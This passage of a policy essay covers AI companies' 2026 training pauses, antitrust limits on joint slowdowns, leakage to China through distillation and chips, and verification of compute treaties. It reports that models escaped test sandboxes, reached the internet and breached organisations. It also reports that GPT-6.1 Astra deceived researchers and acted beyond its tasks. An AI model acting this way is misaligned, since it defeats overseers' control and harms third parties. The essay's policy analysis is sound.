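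Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later in the year without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety. For two weeks, the company suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it was preparing to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

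Rivals did not slow down to match. In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to TheWrap. Most of that money was for AI infrastructure. Meta raised the bottom of its own spending range to $130 billion.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The pause did not cover its products, and Fable 5.1 went on sale the next day.

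OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same week.

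OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers waited only a few weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, because it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

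These pauses are weak evidence that companies can restrain themselves while others race. Most of them followed an accident or a failed test, when carrying on might have brought lawsuits, angry customers or another break-in, so the company already had some reason of its own to stop. It has much less reason to stop over a danger that would fall mainly on other people, or one that has not yet produced an incident. Anthropic's postponement to January is a partial exception, since Amodei told Mathur's readers, through his published essay, that no incident had prompted it.

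The pauses also did the companies little harm. If a company is three months ahead, an 11-day pause uses up about 12 per cent of its lead, while a six-week pause uses up nearly half. Investors seem not to have minded even the six-week pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. They rose about 7 per cent that morning, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

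A longer delay earlier in the year is harder to explain as self-protection. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, which probably erased much of its several-month lead. Only Anthropic knows how large that lead was, and the delay also gave it a reputation for caution that it could market. Still, a company that cared only about staying ahead would probably have released the model sooner.

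Amodei has a theory of why such choices might spread, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, and he thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In the two games, this adds to the payoff from restraint. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, made within hours of Amodei's September essay, gives the theory some support. But admitting evaluators slows a company only a little, and no rival had publicly matched Anthropic's six-week postponement by early December. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field.

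### What competition law allows

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could try to escape by signing a contract to slow down, with penalties for cheating. That contract might be illegal in the United States, where Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever their purpose, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks very much like one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

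The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a formal one. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

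Companies that agree to restrain AI may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general that a sympathetic federal government could not stop.

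Just Security reports that employees of leading AI developers often blame the lack of even modest cooperation on their in-house lawyers' fear of antitrust law. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. By June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines.

The companies want more than guidelines. According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

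Antitrust enforcers from both parties are sceptical of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep smaller ones out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

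The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of competition lawyers and scholars in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not attribute answers to individual experts, but the result matches what enforcers say in public.

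Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do together. In 2014 the antitrust agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and a similar statement could cover jailbreaks or the ways that agents escape from tests. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman has said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. He is right about embedded evaluators, since each company can admit them on its own. This is much less clear for the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on, and Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support.

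Companies in an assurance game might show restraint without an agreement. Each could publish the conditions under which it would pause and let an outside evaluator report whether it had kept to them. Rivals could then see that it had paused before deciding whether to do the same. Lawyers would still have to word these commitments carefully, because a public offer to pause if competitors do can look like an invitation to collude. In a prisoner's dilemma, such announcements would achieve little without penalties.

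A law would deal with both problems. Felstead argues that if Congress required frontier developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The government could also impose penalties that companies may not be able to agree on. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few powerful companies in one country write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Congress could answer part of his objection by having an agency write the rules and requiring it to hear from smaller developers too, instead of adopting limits that the largest companies had already negotiated.

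## How restricted capabilities spread to rivals

An American law could bind every frontier company in the United States and still not cover their rivals abroad, who learn a great deal from American models. A Chinese company can steal a model's weights, train on its answers, read American research, hire the people who did it, or buy or rent American chips to build its own model. How well developers and governments can block these routes affects how long a restriction lasts and how much the United States could slow down before China took the lead.

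### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do without paying to train it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur, and level 2 a competent professional who goes after the easiest targets. Level 3 should stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. Level 4 should withstand most operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 should withstand even the few operations those states prioritise most. RAND thought companies would need years of work and help from government security agencies to reach level 5.

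Companies can make a model's weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people read them, vetting those people and limiting how fast data can leave the servers. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in under three hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 116 days, which gives the company time to notice. A speed limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so the company also needs physical security.

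There is little public evidence of how well any of this works, partly because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft. OpenAI's September pause is not reassuring, since a skilled intruder might find software flaws like the ones its agents used to break out. The law currently adds little protection. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the US government has formally removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, part of a Biden-era rule it never enforced.

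### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of the other model's abilities. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that this is attractive because developers need large amounts of good training data, and prompting a strong model produces it automatically. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation adversarial when outsiders do it covertly, often in breach of the original developer's terms. The new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

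Distillation is especially useful for skills first learned through reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute because the model has to find solutions by trial and error. American companies now use more than half their compute for such methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can instead train on the finished solutions. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

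In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had linked Alibaba to 151 million exchanges, made between May and July through about 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February case. The accounts all used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to connect them. The FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies in a warning the same week.

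Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, run classifiers that look for extraction attempts, and check any reasoning that users send back to the model. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. It says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent but might cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. According to ChinaTalk, testers at OpenAI used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 per cent.

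Both results come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. A 90 per cent cut would leave 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three companies collected in the February case. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, more than DeepSeek used in its small experiment, though matching a frontier model takes far more.

Distillers can also get around the new measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is the hardest skill to protect, because a programming agent often edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record each step. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies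 have copied coding more than any other skill, and coding also speeds up AI research.

Some Chinese developers have doubts about distillation too. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to a Chinese news outlet, was that copying Claude might narrow the gap with it but would make it hard to overtake.

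### Published research and departing staff

Knowing that a capability is possible makes it easier for rivals to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months, though little information was public. Several companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. Developers can publish less, but these cases suggest that this delays rivals by months at best. It also keeps the research from safety researchers and smaller companies.

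Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to stop them from using it, but companies can limit how many people know the most valuable methods. Few researchers seem to leave for China, however. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, so keeping them out would probably harm American AI more than the leaks do.

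### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States and its allies restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need. China can make its own AI chips but not enough good ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

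Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing of the chips in the United States and proof that American customers will not go short. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect its own chip industry. Chinese companies also bought more than a million graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that fall just below the legal limits.

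Other chips are smuggled. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have shifted to other routes.

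Chinese companies get even more computing power by renting it abroad, which American rules long allowed. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives that filled their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to fly home with the trained model.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an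 operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get one, and the public can comment on the rule until 18 January 2027.

If 750 chips each run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model of late 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the 750 chips could perform in a little over five months. Training xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take them more than 50 years. The limit therefore still allows a company to train a model like the best Chinese ones of a year ago, but it makes a frontier training run on rented chips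 very difficult without a licence.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, postponed releases because it had lost access to chips, and a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres. These are early signs from a few weeks when other things were also changing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes export controls as slowing a whole industry, though a single company can still assemble enough chips for one good model. Export controls also limit distillation because, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains, a company needs a lot of compute to train on millions of copied answers.

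### Whether American restraint would give China the lead

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This holds if Chinese projects keep the same pace whatever American companies do, but a follower that learns from the leader's models will also slow down when the leader does. Lifland and colleagues give this as one reason to start with domestic rules, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal.

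ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis tries to measure how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up, using figures from two other organisations. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed.

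Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of compute is worth the same, each is worth 13/4, or about 3.3 months. In general, an advantage of *R* times the compute gives a lead of 3.25 × log₂ *R* months. Halving the compute that American companies use to develop AI would therefore cost them about 3.3 months of the lead that compute gives them. The cost to their actual lead depends on what happens to distillation:

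| Share of compute American companies keep using | Advantage over China | Lead from compute | Lead if distillation always regains 6.5 months | Lead if distillation regains half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 25% | 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | none | 1.1 months |

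The last column is more plausible for deep cuts, because Chinese companies can't regain 6.5 months by copying models that are only two months ahead of their own.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That seems right if the limits halve American compute, but doubtful if they cut it tenfold, as in the earlier example of compute shares. The United States could also offset some of the loss by enforcing its chip controls. If Chinese companies lost half their compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would double and the American lead would grow by the same 3.3 months.

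The calculation assumes that each doubling of compute brings the same gain. If extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, American companies would lose less by giving some up. If AI begins to do most AI research, compute may become more valuable, and they would lose more with each halving. The calculation also assumes that Chinese compute grows as fast as American compute. It compares positions after both sides have adjusted to a rule, which would not change the lead on the day it took effect.

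Milder rules are much less risky. In the earlier toy example, the proposed 90-day wait delayed four generations of models by a total of 87 days. Even if Chinese companies did not slow down, that would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. Later generations would add to the delay, so a rule that was safe for a year might not be safe for three.

### Limiting compute or delaying releases

A government could also leave development alone and make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. This is better for the American lead, because Chinese companies have to wait for new models to learn from.

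Suppose a Chinese company can match an American model seven months after its release by learning from it, or 13 months after its completion by working alone. If the American company finishes the model in January and releases it at once, the rival matches it in August. A three-month delay moves that to November, and a six-month delay to the following February. A longer delay gains no more time, because the rival can match the model by then without help. This is the most that delay could gain, because the example ignores stolen weights, leaked methods and everything the rival can still learn from older models.

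ChinaTalk more cautiously expects release delays to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. American companies would lose sales, but not all of those customers would switch to Chinese competitors. Release delays do little about the danger of self-improving AI, as Model 2 showed. Limits on compute or automated research address that danger directly but give up more of the lead. A government could combine the two, using release delays to regain some of the lead lost to the limits.

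### How reliable the estimates are

The 6.5 months that China regains through distillation is the least well-supported number. The Institute for Progress based it partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, and there is little other direct evidence. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though he starts from a gap of three to six months. 80,000 Hours reports that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips would, but this is the same estimate converted into chips, since four times the chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

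Several writers think such estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that copied answers give a model a good start in reasoning, but disputes that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what the three companies in the February case used Claude for and finds the likely benefit very mixed. Chinese companies have also made advances of their own, perhaps because they are short of chips. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described a DeepSeek design that reduces the computation and memory a model needs and that other Chinese laboratories have adopted. If such advances explain most of the 6.5 months, American restraint would slow China much less than ChinaTalk expects.

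ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more of these improvements, and that Chinese discoveries also help American companies. This is a good reason to doubt that China has a lasting advantage in efficiency, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese companies would improve without American models to copy.

The new defences could help settle the question. If they stop most distillation, and distillation saves rivals about six months, the gap should grow towards 13 months over the next year or so. If it stays near seven, either the estimate was too high or the defences have failed. But the new chip rule followed within weeks, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change.

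The gap between American and Chinese models is also hard to measure. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this, though that figure is a personal estimate. Rankings also change with every release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

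scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the usual figure for the gap between leader and follower measures how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has now. A government thinking about slowing down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If American progress stopped and Chinese companies kept up their recent speed, they would close a seven-month gap in seven months. If they could advance only half as fast without new American models to learn from, it would take 14 months.

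Better measurements may not change many minds in Washington. Qian asked people there how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic has argued that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a larger lead allows restraint only if someone decides in advance how large a lead is enough. Until then, American companies have a reason to keep extending their lead, which they could do partly by using AI to speed up AI development.

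## Agreements between states and how to verify them

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would need a large lead to feel safe. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its companies without such an agreement, which is plausible for mild rules but less so for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. A lasting agreement would therefore have to cover many countries, and each would want to check on the others.

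### What earlier treaties teach

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers were close to having substitutes for the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, so countries gave up little by joining. Members also stopped trading these chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

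The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

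The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an international organisation sends inspectors to check them. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Inspection works best on what a government has declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but the organisation later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

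Unlike the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol, a more capable general-purpose AI model has no safer substitute that offers a government the same advantage. AI is also harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile, because a forbidden model is a file that runs on the same chips as a permitted one. But training a frontier model is harder to hide than a germ-weapons laboratory, which can fit inside a vaccine plant. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Trade measures used in earlier treaties also suit AI well, because few countries make advanced chips.

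### Four possible agreements

In September Amodei described four agreements that the United States might reach with its rivals. The Los Angeles Times lists them from most to least feasible: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and full pacing. Ranking them by how hard it is to catch cheating would give a different order.

The ban on dangerous uses would forbid governments to make biological weapons with AI or to let anyone else do so. A rival could check much of this remotely, by sending dangerous requests to the other country's public chatbots and downloading its open-weight models. It could not check a military laboratory where a few scientists used a private model on an ordinary-looking rack of chips. The ban would therefore be as weak against secret state programmes as the Biological Weapons Convention is. It may still be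 worth signing, because a government benefits from keeping terrorists away from pathogens even if its rival cheats.

A rule requiring tests before release is easier to police because releases are public. Governments would still need to know that the tests were honest and that the company released the model it had submitted. A tester could keep a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. The rule would not cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which only the company's own staff use.

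A speed limit is the hardest of the four to check. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent, and he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. It points to the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which banned explosions in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

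That objection is mostly right. Monitors on the cables between racks could reveal a large training run, but they would struggle to distinguish agents doing AI research from agents working for a bank, because both exchange text and code in much the same way. Inspectors would have to see which models the researchers used and what they used them for. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much AI speeds up the company's progress. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give a rival's inspectors that kind of access to its best laboratory.

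Full pacing is the hardest option for governments politically, but it gives inspectors something large to look for. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, inspectors need to know where the big clusters of chips are and what they are being used for. If it pauses all AI computing, inspectors can check on site that the machines are off. Blunt rules like these are easier to verify than subtle ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants a selective international restriction.

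### A regime built around chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full agreement of this kind. The institute is a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *The Closing Window*, their colleague Barnett (2026) uses a simplified version of the draft to ask whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to. The regime has five parts.

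The parties first limit the computation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

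Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. One would prohibit training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and two others, including one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would prohibit runs above 10²⁷. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the loosest limit but 500 times the strictest. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

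Governments would then find the existing chips and gather them into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Outside these centres, nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would trace sales, look for unusual power use, encourage whistleblowers and demand surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

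The 16-chip limit protects well against the largest training runs but poorly against medium-sized ones. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to perform 10²², so a small laboratory could complete a run that requires approval without requesting it.

Inspectors in the monitored data centres check whether the chips are running existing models, which stays legal, or training new ones. When a developer has approval for a medium-sized training run, the inspectors confirm that the run uses only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

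The parties also track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and rely on a few suppliers of lithography machines and memory.

Finally, the parties restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the agreement. Without these restrictions, better algorithms would gradually make the compute limit useless. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. A government would also struggle to recruit the best ones secretly.

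*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) leaves open which research to forbid. It suggests that a technical body with staff from some of the member countries could be one option for checking compliance. Choosing inspectors is delicate because anyone who understands the research well enough to spot a violation can also take its secrets back to their own country.

Scher and colleagues propose that a council oversee the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, each free to verify the other independently. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Data centre operators would report their computing to the agency, which could lower the computing limit as algorithms improved. Two members can change rules faster than a large agency can, but other countries may not want to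 obey rules written by two rivals.

This regime is only partly selective. People could keep using today's models, and the draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but general-purpose AI would stop advancing, possibly for decades, according to Scher and colleagues. They concede that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies but make an exception for superintelligence. Barnett points out that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it, so readers who think the danger is smaller may still want much of that monitoring, combined with a higher limit.

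### Mechanisms in the hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or a device attached to it, that reports or limits what the chip does. These mechanisms could make inspections less frequent and less intrusive. For example, a trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. Only that chip can reply correctly, because doing so requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. In a related method called remote attestation, the chip sends a signed record of the software it is running.

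These mechanisms are not ready to support a treaty between hostile states. Barnett describes the existing work as prototypes and demonstrations that developers must still harden against attacks by governments. This is hard because the government under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and can take them apart. The owner of an older chip could also decline a software update that added the monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and Barnett suggests adding tamper-proof cameras.

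Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more optimistic. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his plan for an American-Chinese deal, under which each country would regulate its own companies while the other verified the results. It claims about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are roughly right, cost is not the main obstacle.

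The remaining 1 per cent could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, an invented figure, 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000. Kokotajlo's plan assumes that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, but under a full halt the open projects would stop advancing and even a slow secret project would eventually pass them.

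If governments do not trust any of the monitoring, they can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm the shutdown. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also deprive everyone of the AI they already use.

### How a compute limit loses its force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a run needs *N* chips today and efficiency improves *r* times a year, the number falls to *M* after ln(*N*/*M*) / ln *r* years. For a run that now needs 10,000 chips, this gives:

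| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 100 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

The middle column shows when the run would fit inside the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. With a threefold gain each year, diplomats would have a few years to renegotiate the limit, but with a 60-fold gain the treaty might be obsolete before national parliaments had ratified it.

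The calculation assumes that the run takes the same number of days and uses chips of today's quality. Faster chips would shorten the times. The last column is the least certain because the weights of a large model take up far more memory than one chip has. The model would therefore also have to shrink. Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small runs than for large ones. Efficiency gains would slow if the research restrictions worked, which is why Scher and colleagues include those restrictions despite disliking them.

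Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year. A regulator who lowered the limit once a year based on the average trend could respond to the next such discovery many months late.

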